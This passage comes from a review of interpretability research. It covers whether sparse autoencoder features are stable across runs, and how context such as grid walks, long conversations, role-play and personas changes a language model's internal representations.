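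These columns had room to learn a great deal, so they are less random than they sound. A column with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that point. By comparison, two random directions in the main model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

A stricter version, whose columns stayed fixed, did clearly worse at reconstruction (58%) and at editing facts. But its best single features identified properties such as a person's profession or the language of a text with 70% accuracy, the same as an ordinary SAE's. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, one will often fit a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the usual tests, not a verdict on SAEs. The results do mean that a readable label, or one feature that tracks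 a human category, is weak evidence that the model has a matching unit.

### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that stable features exist and that their theory explains why SAEs still disagree. They assume that a model builds every representation by adding up at most K feature directions from a fixed dictionary of M, and that these directions are distinct enough to be recovered from their sum. If the features also occur in a rich enough variety of combinations, the dictionary is unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary can describe every representation exactly with fewer than K active features at a time, and a dictionary with fewer than M entries can describe them all exactly only if it sometimes uses at least 2K active features.

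Nobody knows M for a real model, and it is probably far larger than any dictionary. The main theorem therefore concerns dictionaries that are too small. Suppose that a feature is active in a share p of the texts. A dictionary of size m is guaranteed to find it if

p ≥ C·T(m)

Here T(m) is the combined share of all features outside the m most common, and C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so rarer features qualify and the common ones stay. Peng and colleagues call this the recovery principle.

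A dictionary of features is like a small vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree in a field, they would then need a second word that means "without the sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" take up no more room in the vocabulary and describe the lone tree with one word instead of two, so a good vocabulary will tend to have them.

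The theorem's guarantee is weak. For example, if a feature's share falls with the square of its rank, the theorem guarantees only that a dictionary of 10,000 entries contains about 100 of the true features, up to a constant factor. The guarantee also holds only if training comes close to the best possible dictionary and allows the right number of active features. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

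The theory predicts that many features of small dictionaries will reappear in all larger ones, that dictionaries trained on different sets of texts will share the features common in both sets, and that large enough dictionaries will contain general features together with their special cases. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two models, using 90 million texts and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

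About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 had a match at all five larger sizes, by the same 0.7 threshold that Paulo and Belrose used. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59% of the features matched. For comparison, the directions along which the data vary most, found by principal component analysis, matched in at most 15% of cases and usually in about 1%, so the similarity of the texts doesn't explain the overlap.

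The third prediction was tested on known hierarchies of word beginnings, cities and biological species. On average, dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 features recovered every level of these hierarchies best. The table shows how the share of words starting with "a" on which the general "a" feature was active changed as the dictionaries grew.

| Dictionary size | Words starting "ab" | Words starting "ap" | Words starting "as" |
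|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" were active on most of these words instead. The largest dictionary had those features and a general one. Peng and colleagues use pets as an example to explain this. With one column available for pets, a dictionary learns "pet". With two, it learns "pet that is a dog" and "pet that is a cat", so no single feature is active for all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat". The dip at the middle size disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, so codes that are too sparse may be as much the cause as dictionaries that are too small.

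Dorrell reaches the opposite conclusion, that splitting continues for as long as the dictionary grows. If two features together rebuild an activation, a single new feature pointing in that activation's direction would rebuild it with a smaller penalty. In the extreme, the best dictionary has one feature for each data point, which is far more than any real dictionary has. The two results also assume different training objectives. Dorrell's SAE penalizes the strength of every active feature, so using a general feature always adds to the penalty. The SAEs of Peng and colleagues allow a fixed number of active features and don't penalize their strength, so dropping "pet" brings no benefit when there is room for it.

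Paulo and Belrose's findings are easier to reconcile with the theory. Seventy percent of 4,096 features is about 2,900, or 2% of the largest dictionary. Nearly every run may well find the same few thousand common features, while runs differ on a long tail of rarer ones.

A bigger reservation is that both models were text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into a single list of numbers for comparing or searching texts. The activations inside a language model belong to single tokens. They also carry information for predicting the next word, and things like the tags that bind Alice to France. Peng and colleagues leave such activations for future work. Until someone studies them, the best evidence for stable features concerns what a passage is about, and we can infer little from it about how a word's representation shifts with its sentence.

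### What each kind of SAE can find

An SAE's form limits which features it can find, however well it is trained. In a standard SAE, a feature is active when a weighted sum of the activation's numbers passes a threshold, so a flat boundary separates the activations where the feature is active from those where it is inactive. If a model represented temperature as positions along a straight line, no such feature could be active for lukewarm water but inactive for both cold and hot water.

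Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, tested standard SAEs on artificial data in which each concept was a cluster of points. The SAEs had a feature with a perfect detection score of 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the rest, but no feature scored above 0.5 for one that a flat boundary couldn't separate.

TopK features compete with one another, which makes their boundaries more flexible, but the number of active features is the same for every input. In a second experiment, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variation in a cluster only when it had more active features than the cluster had dimensions, so a setting that suits a simple concept has too few active features for a complicated one.

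To handle both problems, Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, an SAE that stores prototypes, measures how far the activation is from each, and turns on a varying number of the closest ones. This resembles the theory that people compare an object with stored prototypes. In the first experiment, SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters, though they had designed it with such clusters in mind. They warn that its features can become too specialised, and they don't consider it the best SAE for every purpose. They conclude more broadly that different kinds of SAE aren't interchangeable, because each finds some concepts and misses others.

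### Concepts shaped like curves

Lukewarm water is easier for a feature to pick out if temperatures lie along a curve, because a flat boundary can separate a middle section of the curve from the rest. The dictionary may then contain a separate feature for each section.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that activations for days, temperatures, ages and colours in the language model Llama 3.1 8B lay on smooth curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds, with similar values next to each other. When they moved an activation gradually from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output also changed gradually, so the shape affects what the model does.

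An SAE could represent a circle of weekdays by combining about four features that point north, south, east and west. It needs opposite directions because codes can't be negative. It could also use one feature for each day. The usual sparsity penalty favours the second option, because the penalty is lower when one feature points straight at a day than when two have to be added together.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE and found that features covered different but overlapping parts of a shape in the model's activations. Rebuilding a shape took many more features than it had dimensions. Among the features for calendar years, some were active for years with the same last digit, and others for years in the same decade. Someone who read these features' labels one at a time would not learn that the model arranges years in order.

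Bhalla and colleagues worked out which features belonged to the same shape by looking at which ones tended to be active together and which almost never were; the angles between columns were no help. They recovered the shapes for temperature and colour, and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Peng and colleagues believe their theory can accommodate such shapes, because features with unrelated directions can trace a curve together if their strengths rise and fall in the right pattern.

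Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, keep the list fixed but make its units wider. Their block-sparse featurizers divide the columns into blocks of equal size, such as three, and rebuild an activation as

x̂ = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + D_G z_G

Each D_g contains the columns of one block, and each z_g is a vector of a few numbers, which may be negative. For any one activation, only a few of these vectors are nonzero. The magnitude of z_g represents how strongly the concept is present, and its direction represents which version of the concept it is. For example, a single block could represent the day of the week, with Tuesday and Friday as different directions within it.

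On artificial data made of known shapes, these featurizers recovered 93 to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with 53% for a TopK SAE. That is partly because Fel and colleagues generated the data the way their method assumes. Their results for real image models are more informative. In one model, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they were allowed 16. In another, earlier researchers had found neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. SAE features had divided those angles more finely, while a single block covered all of them.

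Rotating the columns within a block leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so two training runs could learn the same block with every column different. The stable unit would then be a small region of activation space rather than a direction. This hasn't been shown for language models, since the experiments used only artificial data and image models.

### Does the model lack fixed features?

Disagreement between training runs doesn't show that a model lacks fixed features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations built from fixed features, and most of the SAEs still missed over 90% of those features. As Paulo and Belrose explain, runs disagree because the training objective has many local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve, and the random start affects which one training reaches.

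Agreement between dictionaries doesn't prove that their features are the model's concepts. Principal component analysis returns the same directions every time on the same data, and few people would call those directions the model's concepts. Two SAEs can also make the same mistake, such as learning "red square" as one feature when the model computes with colour and shape separately. The matches between dictionaries trained on different texts are therefore better evidence than matches on the same texts would be, although a shared training objective could still produce shared mistakes.

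Bhalla and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that the model's structure is fixed but consists of curves and surfaces, which different runs divide in different, equally valid ways. This can't explain all the disagreement between runs. If two runs each divide a circle into the same number of equal pieces, four or more, every column in one run is within 45 degrees of its partner in the other, so the columns would count as shared by Paulo and Belrose's threshold. Runs can disagree more over surfaces with more dimensions, and over choices such as whether to describe a year by its decade or its last digit.

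On balance, the evidence suggests that the methods miss a lot, and it leaves open whether everything they miss could be listed. How much this matters depends on what the dictionary is used for. If two dictionaries rebuild activations equally well, a weighted sum that works on one reconstruction should work about as well on the other, and one can compute it from either dictionary's code. A readout that predicts which drinks suit a truck driver could therefore still work after a change of dictionary, but a claim that the model represents "goes well with doughnuts" as one particular entry might no longer hold, especially if the property is rare. Many properties that matter for ad hoc categories are probably rare, since few texts depend on whether a basketball floats.

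## How context changes a language model's representations

Even a dictionary that lists the right features could mislead if a model uses them differently after a long stretch of text. Every activation reflects the earlier words, so some change is routine. Since 2025, researchers have reported larger changes within a single prompt, such as the model's representations of familiar words taking on a new arrangement, or its representations of the true and false answers to a question swapping places.

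### Words on a grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations"), placed 16 ordinary words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then wrote a long list of words by moving around the grid, each time to a random neighbour (a word directly above, below or beside the current one). The model Llama-3.1-8B saw only the list and had to predict the next word, so it did well if it named any neighbour of the current word.

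Park and colleagues averaged the activations from each word's recent appearances and plotted the averages along the first two principal components (the directions of greatest variation). With enough of the list in the prompt, the plot looked like the grid. A ring of words gave a similar result. In layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were close together, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring, where the researchers had put them. The researchers point out that people who watch pictures in such a sequence form a comparable map in a brain region around the hippocampus.

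To measure how well the activations fit the grid, they used a quantity called the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every i and j, so it counts each pair twice. For example, suppose "apple", "bird", "car" and "sand" form a ring in that order, and their average activations lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. If the activations follow the ring order around the square, neighbours are 1 apart and the energy is 8. If "bird" and "car" swap corners, two of the four neighbouring pairs lie on diagonals, with a squared distance of 2, and the energy rises to 12.

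The energy would also be low if every word had the same activation, but the words stayed apart in the plots. Park and colleagues also got similar, though noisier, results after rescaling the activations so that a collapse to a single activation couldn't lower the energy.

The energy fell as the list grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model works out the structure first and then uses it. In a rough test of this, they replaced the coordinates of the last word's activation on the first two components with those of another word. On the ring, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 61% of the time, compared with 20% when they changed nothing. Replacing three coordinates raised this to 77%. A word's place on the map therefore affects the prediction but doesn't fully determine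 it.

### A new order for the days of the week

Unlike the words on the grid, the days of the week have a natural order, and language models' representations of them form a circle. Park and colleagues made a new ring by linking days that aren't normally adjacent, then gave the model pairs of neighbours from that ring. At first the model predicted days according to their usual order, but it soon stopped, and with more pairs it learned to predict the new neighbours.

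The usual circle remained in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Suppose the new ring links each day to the one two days later (Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday and so on). If the usual circle has a radius of 1, neighbours in the new ring are 1.56 apart on it, which gives an energy of about 34 for the new ring. On a second circle of the same size that follows the new order, they are only 0.87 apart, and the energy is about 10.5. An activation's energy is the sum of the energies in each dimension, so Park and colleagues could calculate it for each pair of components. It fell in the third and fourth, where the new ring was.

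So the model learned the new order without erasing the old one. A readout that found Tuesday's usual neighbours from the first two components should still work, even while the model is predicting something else. This change is mild for a fixed dictionary, because the old directions keep their meaning and the activations gain new coordinates. But the dictionary also needs a way to describe those new coordinates, and that depends on how the model produces them.

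### Could copying produce the map?

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) argues that the model can solve the grid task with induction circuits, without a map. If "bird" came after "apple" earlier, an induction circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Attention heads called previous-token heads copy information about each word into the activation of the word after it. Other attention heads, called induction heads, then find the words that followed earlier appearances of the current word. These predictions are always valid because every step on the grid leads to a neighbour.

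Arditi reproduced the grid in Llama-3.1-8B. After a thousand tokens, the model gave about 90% of its probability to valid neighbours. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads reduced that share to about 40%, but the grid remained visible in the plot. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced it to about 30% and broke up the grid. Switching off 32 other heads chosen at random left the share at about 85%.

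Previous-token heads might also explain the map itself. Each time "apple" appears, they add something of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Averaged over many appearances, the activation for word i becomes roughly

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (the average of eⱼ over all neighbours j of word i)

When Arditi applied this step once to 16 random vectors, the plot of the vectors turned into a grid. A ring of ten words shows why. If the words start as perpendicular vectors of length 1, one round of mixing raises the cosine similarity between neighbours from 0 to 0.67, and between words two steps apart from 0 to 0.17. All other pairs stay at 0.

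If this is right, the representations of words can move relative to each other while the feature directions stay fixed. For example, the activation for "apple" would contain some of the "bird" direction, and a sparse code could record this by making both features active.

Real attention heads transform what they copy, so Arditi's explanation works only if the copy keeps part of the word's original direction. If the heads wrote "the previous word was bird" in a direction unrelated to "bird", as in the separate slots that Bogdan and Lindsey found, neighbours would be no more alike than before. Words two steps apart would be more alike, because they share a neighbour. Arditi acknowledges that the formula simplifies the copying step and doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear when the heads are active from the start.

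The model also seems to use the map to make its predictions. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the three dimensions that held most of the map, and the probability on valid neighbours fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing three random dimensions had no effect. Switching off 32 copying heads lowered the probability to 28%, and removing the map as well lowered it to 20%, barely above the 18.8% expected by chance. These results fit a compromise in which the copying heads make the map and the model partly relies on it.

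Ransome also compared the planes in which the map appeared. Different walks gave similar planes when the words kept their places on the grid, but moving the same words to different places gave almost unrelated planes. So the model doesn't have permanent "row" and "column" axes that it uses for any set of words. A left-to-right axis found in one prompt wouldn't work for a prompt with a different grid, and a dictionary would describe the map better through the words that make it up.

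In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that copying is only part of the explanation. They alternated stretches of a grid walk with stretches of a ring walk over the same 16 words. When each walk supplied half of the text, both shapes appeared in the activations, in perpendicular subspaces. They argue that a model which only copied pairs would have blended the two. They also moved the last activation from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, which made the model prefer grid neighbours, even ones that had never been next to each other in the ring prompt. But those words had almost certainly been next to each other in the grid prompt, so copying there could have produced the preference. Normalised energy, their measure of fit, also rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the ring text grew longer, which means the fit got slightly worse.

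Their steering experiment is better evidence. They subtracted the average activation in ring prompts from the average in grid prompts and added the result to activations in new ring prompts. This produced about 45% of the difference in preference between the two kinds of prompt, while random vectors of the same length did almost nothing. A single vector can't specify every word's neighbours, so the model may have a general signal for which structure the prompt uses.

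### Knowing the map without using it

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found that models mostly can't use the grid to answer other questions about it, the way people can with a street plan they have learned. They first reproduced the maps in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models. The models predicted neighbours well when the list was at the start of their own reply and they only had to continue it. They did much worse when the list was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, although the map was just as clear in their activations.

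In a harder task, the model saw the list of words from the walk, then several examples of a rule, such as matching each word with the one two places below it, and had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy on a four-by-four grid was about 40%. Some models scored over 75% when Lepori and colleagues gave the coordinates of every word instead of a walk, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty. The words' activations also fitted the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call a representation like this inert, meaning that researchers can decode it but it plays no causal part in the model's answer.

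They also tried models that write out their reasoning, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These did better when the words lay along a line but failed on grids, though Gemini 2.5 Pro applied the rules almost perfectly when it had the coordinates. Newer models may well do better. The smaller models' result fits Arditi's explanation, because remembering pairs is enough to continue a walk but not to find a word two places below another.

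Results from the grid may also generalise poorly to other kinds of context. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, treated the activations for successive tokens as points on a path and measured the angle between each step and the next, which is zero on a straight path. In Gemma-2-27B, paths through new five-word walks on a grid became straighter as the earlier text grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, and the model's scores for valid neighbours rose too. Straightness and these scores had a correlation of 0.99 across the five lengths tested. However, almost any two quantities that rise steadily with the length of a text will be strongly correlated, and the new walks could contain word pairs from the earlier text.

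When the text was instead a list of answered questions followed by a new question, changes in straightness didn't track how well the model did. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models have several ways of adapting to context and that the task determines which one they use. A dictionary that works on the grid might therefore fail on a list of answered questions.

### Facts that reverse during a conversation

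Ordinary conversation can also change how a model represents an answer. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates true answers from false ones. They wrote yes-or-no questions about basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with "yes" right as often as "no". They gave the model Gemma 3 27B each question with each answer and recorded the activation at the answer. This let them measure even answers that the model wouldn't have given. They fitted a readout, φ, that scores true answers higher than false ones.

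They summarised the results with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

For example, if "no" scores 3 and "yes" scores −2 for the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores swap, it subtracts 5. A negative total means the readout tends to rank the false answers above the true ones.

The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few wrong answers. The margin became negative, even for new questions about science. The same thing happened with a readout for ethical and unethical answers. But the first readout might have measured which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one, rather than truth itself. To rule this out, the researchers fitted it again on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day prompts. They always labelled the answers by the real facts, so the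 new readout had to pick out the true answer even when the model was supposed to say the opposite.

They then replayed two conversations that other models had produced. One was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. In both cases, the margin became negative for questions about the topic but stayed roughly the same for general questions. The model's own answers changed in a similar way.

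| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

What counts as a correct answer about a model's consciousness is open to argument, which is partly why Lampinen and colleagues added the chakras.

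The margin changed even when Gemma hadn't written the conversation, and a live version of the consciousness conversation, in which Gemma wrote its own replies, gave similar results. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as they took turns. The margin also moved part of the way back towards the true answers after a single exchange at the end of the chakra conversation, in which the user asked for a review and the model criticised its earlier answers.

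Stories changed the margin much less than the conversations did. After a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about it hardly changed. The margin changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model reading it.

The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in a 4-billion-parameter version. Lampinen and colleagues can't tell whether this is because of size itself or because small models follow long texts less well. They reproduced only the opposite-day result in Qwen3 14B, another company's model, because that model answered the questions about consciousness no better than chance to begin with.

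They also tried steering, or adding a direction to the model's activations to change its output. This required a direction from just before the answer, so they fitted one that predicted whether the right answer was "yes". Without a conversation, adding it made the model more likely to say "yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakra conversation, adding the same direction made it more likely to say "no". For the questions about consciousness, the effect was similar with and without the conversation. A steering direction tested in one long conversation could therefore have the opposite effect in another.

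### Did the answers move, or did the axis change?

These reversals have two possible explanations. The answers may have moved along an axis that still means the same thing, as when new evidence moves a claim from "probably false" to "probably true". Or the axis may have changed, so that the direction that used to mark true answers now marks false ones. A fixed dictionary column can describe answers that move along an axis, since the feature's strength can vary between activations, but the column's direction can't change to follow a changing axis.

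The results on general questions are better explained by some answers moving along the axis than by the axis itself reversing. If the whole axis had reversed during the chakra conversation, the answers about sound in a vacuum should have reversed too, but they didn't. After the conversation, the same direction still separated true from false answers for most topics. Only the answers about chakras and closely related topics had moved to the opposite side.

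Turning a model's axis by less than 90 degrees can weaken a readout along the old direction, but can't reverse it unless the answers also move along the axis. If the answers keep their places and the axis turns by an angle θ, an answer that scored 1 on the old direction now scores cos θ. That score is 0.57 after a turn of 55 degrees, and becomes negative only when the turn exceeds 90 degrees.

The opposite-day result is harder to interpret because all the questions reversed together. It seems simpler to suppose that the axis represented the expected answer all along, and that "factual" was the wrong label, than that the axis itself reversed. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) has a clearer example of this kind of mistake. It uses texts that give a fact about each of two people, and measures how activations change when a question switches from one person to the other. The direction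 of this change stayed nearly the same when other names replaced the originals, with average cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.93, but reversed when the text mentioned the two people in the opposite order. The direction therefore meant "second rather than first". If Alice had come before Bob in every text, a researcher might have labelled it "Bob rather than Alice", then found that it meant the reverse in texts that mentioned Bob first.

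Lampinen's second readout could have a similar problem if it measures what the current speaker believes. On opposite day, the speaker knows the truth and says the reverse, so the readout would still pick out the true answers and pass that test. In the chakra conversation, the speaker appears to believe the claims, so answers about chakras would reverse but answers about sound wouldn't. In the argument about consciousness, the scores would change whenever the speaker changed. A story would change the scores little, because its writer isn't claiming that anyone lives inside the sun.

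On this reading, neither the axis nor its meaning changes. Lampinen and colleagues also explain their results by role-play, but warn researchers not to assume that a direction means the same thing throughout a conversation. The difference is partly about how to define the direction's meaning. If it is defined as "true in the real world", the meaning changes when the topic is chakras, but if it is defined as "true according to the speaker", the meaning stays the same. Under either definition, a researcher who labeled the direction "factual" based on short, neutral texts and used it to catch false statements would miss some of them.

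The steering result fits this reading less well, since the same steering had opposite effects. But a feature's effect can vary even if what it detects doesn't, as Hoang and colleagues found when they removed features in different contexts. Lampinen and colleagues also don't treat the steering result as a test of the factuality readout, because the steering direction came from a different position in the text.

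### Refitting the axis

A more direct test of whether an axis turns is to fit it separately in each context and measure the angle between the results. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, did something close to this with four models. For each statement, they told the model both to support it and to refute it, then subtracted the activation for the false side from that for the true side. They then did the same with a relevant text added to the prompt. The two differences were almost perpendicular in early layers. They were closest in direction in the middle layers but never pointed exactly the same way. The angle was larger when the added text contradicted what the model had learned in training. In the last layer of a Llama model, such texts turned the direction 13 to 22 degrees further than random texts did.

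This shows that context changes the direction, but it's less clear that the direction represents truth. Swapping the true and false labels would change the sign of both differences and leave the angle between them the same. So the angle measures how context affects the contrast between supporting and refuting a statement, whichever is right.

Other concepts give better evidence for directions that change with context. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) reports a separate direction for agreement at each turn of a discussion. Directions from neighbouring turns were the most alike, and all the directions became more alike as the discussion went on. Some turns had as few as five examples of each kind, so the directions must be noisy. But noise would make all of them less alike, and there is no obvious reason why it would leave neighbours the most similar. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models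 Represent Behaviours* describes the same kind of change for character traits. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness depended on which persona a prompt had given the model, and the differences accompanied changes in how well steering and readouts worked.

A fixed dictionary could still represent a trait whose direction depends on the persona by combining a shared feature with others for particular personas. A single column labelled "assertive" would not be enough. How much the personas share therefore matters, but a low similarity between two fitted directions does not prove that they share little, because in thousands of dimensions many different directions can separate the same examples.

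### What role-play changes

If models only play a part in these conversations, they might still represent the facts as they ordinarily do. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this with historical characters such as Charles Darwin. The test statements included false claims that a character would have believed (for Darwin, that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves) and false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. A readout trained on ordinary true and false statements scored both kinds.

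A prompt describing the character was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as that person every time. But its representations of claims the character would have believed stayed close to those of other falsehoods, shifting only slightly towards "true". Giving the model up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life had a similarly small effect. This looks quite different from the chakra conversation, where the answers crossed the boundary between "true" and "false".

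A likely reason for the difference is what the model had already said. A prompt about Darwin doesn't make the model argue for the aether, whereas the model's side of the chakra conversation had contained claims about chakras for several turns. If so, the representation of a claim depends less on which character the model is playing than on whether that character has committed to it, which would also explain why stories have so little effect. Model size is unlikely to be the reason, since Lampinen and colleagues found larger effects in larger models and Sturgeon's model was more than twice the size of theirs. Who makes the claim doesn't seem to matter either, since Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results whether they put the statements in the user's message or in the model's reply.

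One result from Sturgeon and colleagues counts against a single axis for "true according to the speaker". They fitted a second readout to separate the falsehoods a character would have believed from those it would have rejected, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the one for truth (cosine −0.003). What a character would believe and what is true therefore appear to be separate features in that model. The model could still have an axis for what the speaker has asserted in the conversation, which seems necessary to explain the chakra result.

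Changing the model's weights had larger effects than changing its prompt. After training on examples of a character's answers, a newly fitted truth direction was close to the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 or 0.97 depending on the comparison. After more thorough training, which also had the model describe itself in character, the average similarity was only 0.40. It was about 0.58 in a model with emergent misalignment, where training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model harmful more generally. Such training could therefore make an existing dictionary out of date in a way that a new prompt doesn't. Sturgeon and colleagues refitted the direction only for the models they had trained, so they didn't measure how far a prompt alone can turn it.

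## Sparse dictionaries that use context

A standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) gets information about earlier text only from the current activation. Since 2025, researchers have built several versions that use more of the text, and these versions differ in what context can change.

Context can affect the code if the encoder computes it from earlier tokens as well as the current one. It can also affect the prior over codes, the assumption built into training about which codes are likely before the activation is seen. For example, a prior might favour codes in which a feature that is active on one token stays active on the next. Or context could change the directions, so that the same column would point one way in a tax form and another in a long conversation about chakras. Only a method that changes the directions would let a single column follow an axis that changes direction, as the assertiveness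 axis seems to do from one persona to another.

### The independence prior

In *Priors in Time*, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues work out what a standard SAE assumes about successive tokens. The training loss for a text is a sum with one squared error and one sparsity penalty for each token. If we read the penalty as minus the logarithm of a probability, the prior over all the codes in a text of T tokens is

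P(z₁, z₂, …, z_T) ∝ e^(−λ|z₁|) × e^(−λ|z₂|) × … × e^(−λ|z_T|)

The code for token t is z_t, and |z_t| is the sum of its strengths. Because the prior probability splits into one factor per token, it treats the tokens as independent. Suppose a feature for chess is active at strength 1 on three of six tokens. The penalty is 3λ whether those are the first three tokens, as when the topic changes from chess to something else, or every other token, so the prior treats the two patterns as equally likely. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but it allows the same number of active features at token 500 as at token 5.

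Codes for successive activations can be correlated even when the prior treats them as independent, because successive activations are often similar and similar activations usually have similar codes. The prior affects which code is chosen when several would reconstruct an activation about equally well. It also influences which dictionary the model learns.

Lubana and colleagues measured how well these assumptions fit the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took activations from the same position in many texts and averaged the squared cosine similarity over all pairs. One divided by this average estimates how many dimensions the activations fill. For example, if every activation pointed along one of 50 perpendicular directions, each equally common, two activations would share a direction one time in 50, so the average would be 1/50 and the estimate would be 50. In both models,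 the estimate rose steadily with position in the text. It stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the tokens within each text.

They conclude that later activations need more features, but this doesn't quite follow. In the example of the 50 directions, each activation needs only one feature, although together the activations fill 50 dimensions. Activations late in a text may vary more because the texts have diverged, without any single activation being more complicated. The derivation of the measure also assumes a fixed list of directions whose strengths change along the text, so the result isn't evidence against fixed directions.

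In another measurement, a weighted sum of the activations at the 500 preceding tokens reproduced up to 80% of an activation's variance. Chance accounts for some of this, but 500 random directions would capture only about 22% of a typical vector in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. The weights were chosen using the activation being reproduced, so the 80% measures overlap with earlier activations, not how well they predict later ones.

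A November 2025 version of the paper also proves that a tight limit on the number of active features can make neighbouring points use different ones. Suppose an SAE can use only one feature at a time, and the activations fill a small patch of a flat surface. The multiples of one direction form a line, and most of the patch lies off that line. To rebuild the whole patch, the SAE has to switch features as the activation moves across it. The same happens whenever the limit is smaller than the number of dimensions in which the activations vary locally. This is called support switching, because a code's support is its set of active features. As a result, the list of labels might change completely from one token to the next even when the model's state changes only slightly.

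The proof holds only if reconstruction is almost exact, because a small enough patch is close to a line anyway. It also applies only where the limit is too small. A limit of 20 is more than enough for a circle of weekdays, so when SAEs divide such a circle into separate features, the cause must be something else, such as the sparsity penalty.

### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues relax the prior by splitting each activation into a part that resembles the earlier text and a part that is new. They called the method Temporal Feature Analysis in 2025 and "Temporal SAE" when they published it in 2026. Another method has the second name, so the first is clearer. For each token, the analyser does the following:

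1. It multiplies the activations by the transposed dictionary and sets negative results to zero, which gives a rough code for every token so far.
2. An attention layer compares the current token with the earlier ones and mixes their rough codes, giving more weight to better matches. The mixture is the predicted code, p_t.
3. It subtracts Dp_t from the activation and applies an ordinary TopK encoder to the remainder. This gives the novel code, n_t, which is sparse.
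4. It rebuilds the activation as x̂_t = D(p_t + n_t).

For example, suppose that the columns for "dog", "park" and "ball" are perpendicular, and that two earlier tokens have the codes (2, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0). Weighting them equally gives a predicted code of (2, 1, 0). If the current activation corresponds to the code (2, 1, 3), the novel code is (0, 0, 3), and only "ball" counts towards the limit on active features. The current activation helps to choose which earlier tokens to mix, so the predicted code is not strictly a prediction.

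The code therefore depends on context. The prior also changes and now requires only the novel codes to be independent, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge is still an assumption. The directions remain fixed, because both codes use the same D in every text. In the texts they examined, the predicted codes relied mainly on about 2,000 columns and the novel codes on about 8,000. The predicted codes varied along only 20 to 30 directions, each a mixture of many columns. Mixtures of 2,000 columns can point in a huge range of directions, so the method could follow an axis whose direction changes with context, but the labels of the individual columns would then explain very little.

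The method rebuilt activations as well as standard SAEs did. After training on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B, it explained 73% of the variance on stories, 79% on web text and 75% on code, compared with 72%, 79% and 75% for a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the average number of active features instead of the number for each token. The predicted part made up about three quarters of the reconstruction's length, but on its own it explained only 11 to 17% of the variance, while the novel part explained 64 to 66%. This suggests the predicted part is large mainly because it contains the part of the activations that hardly changes.

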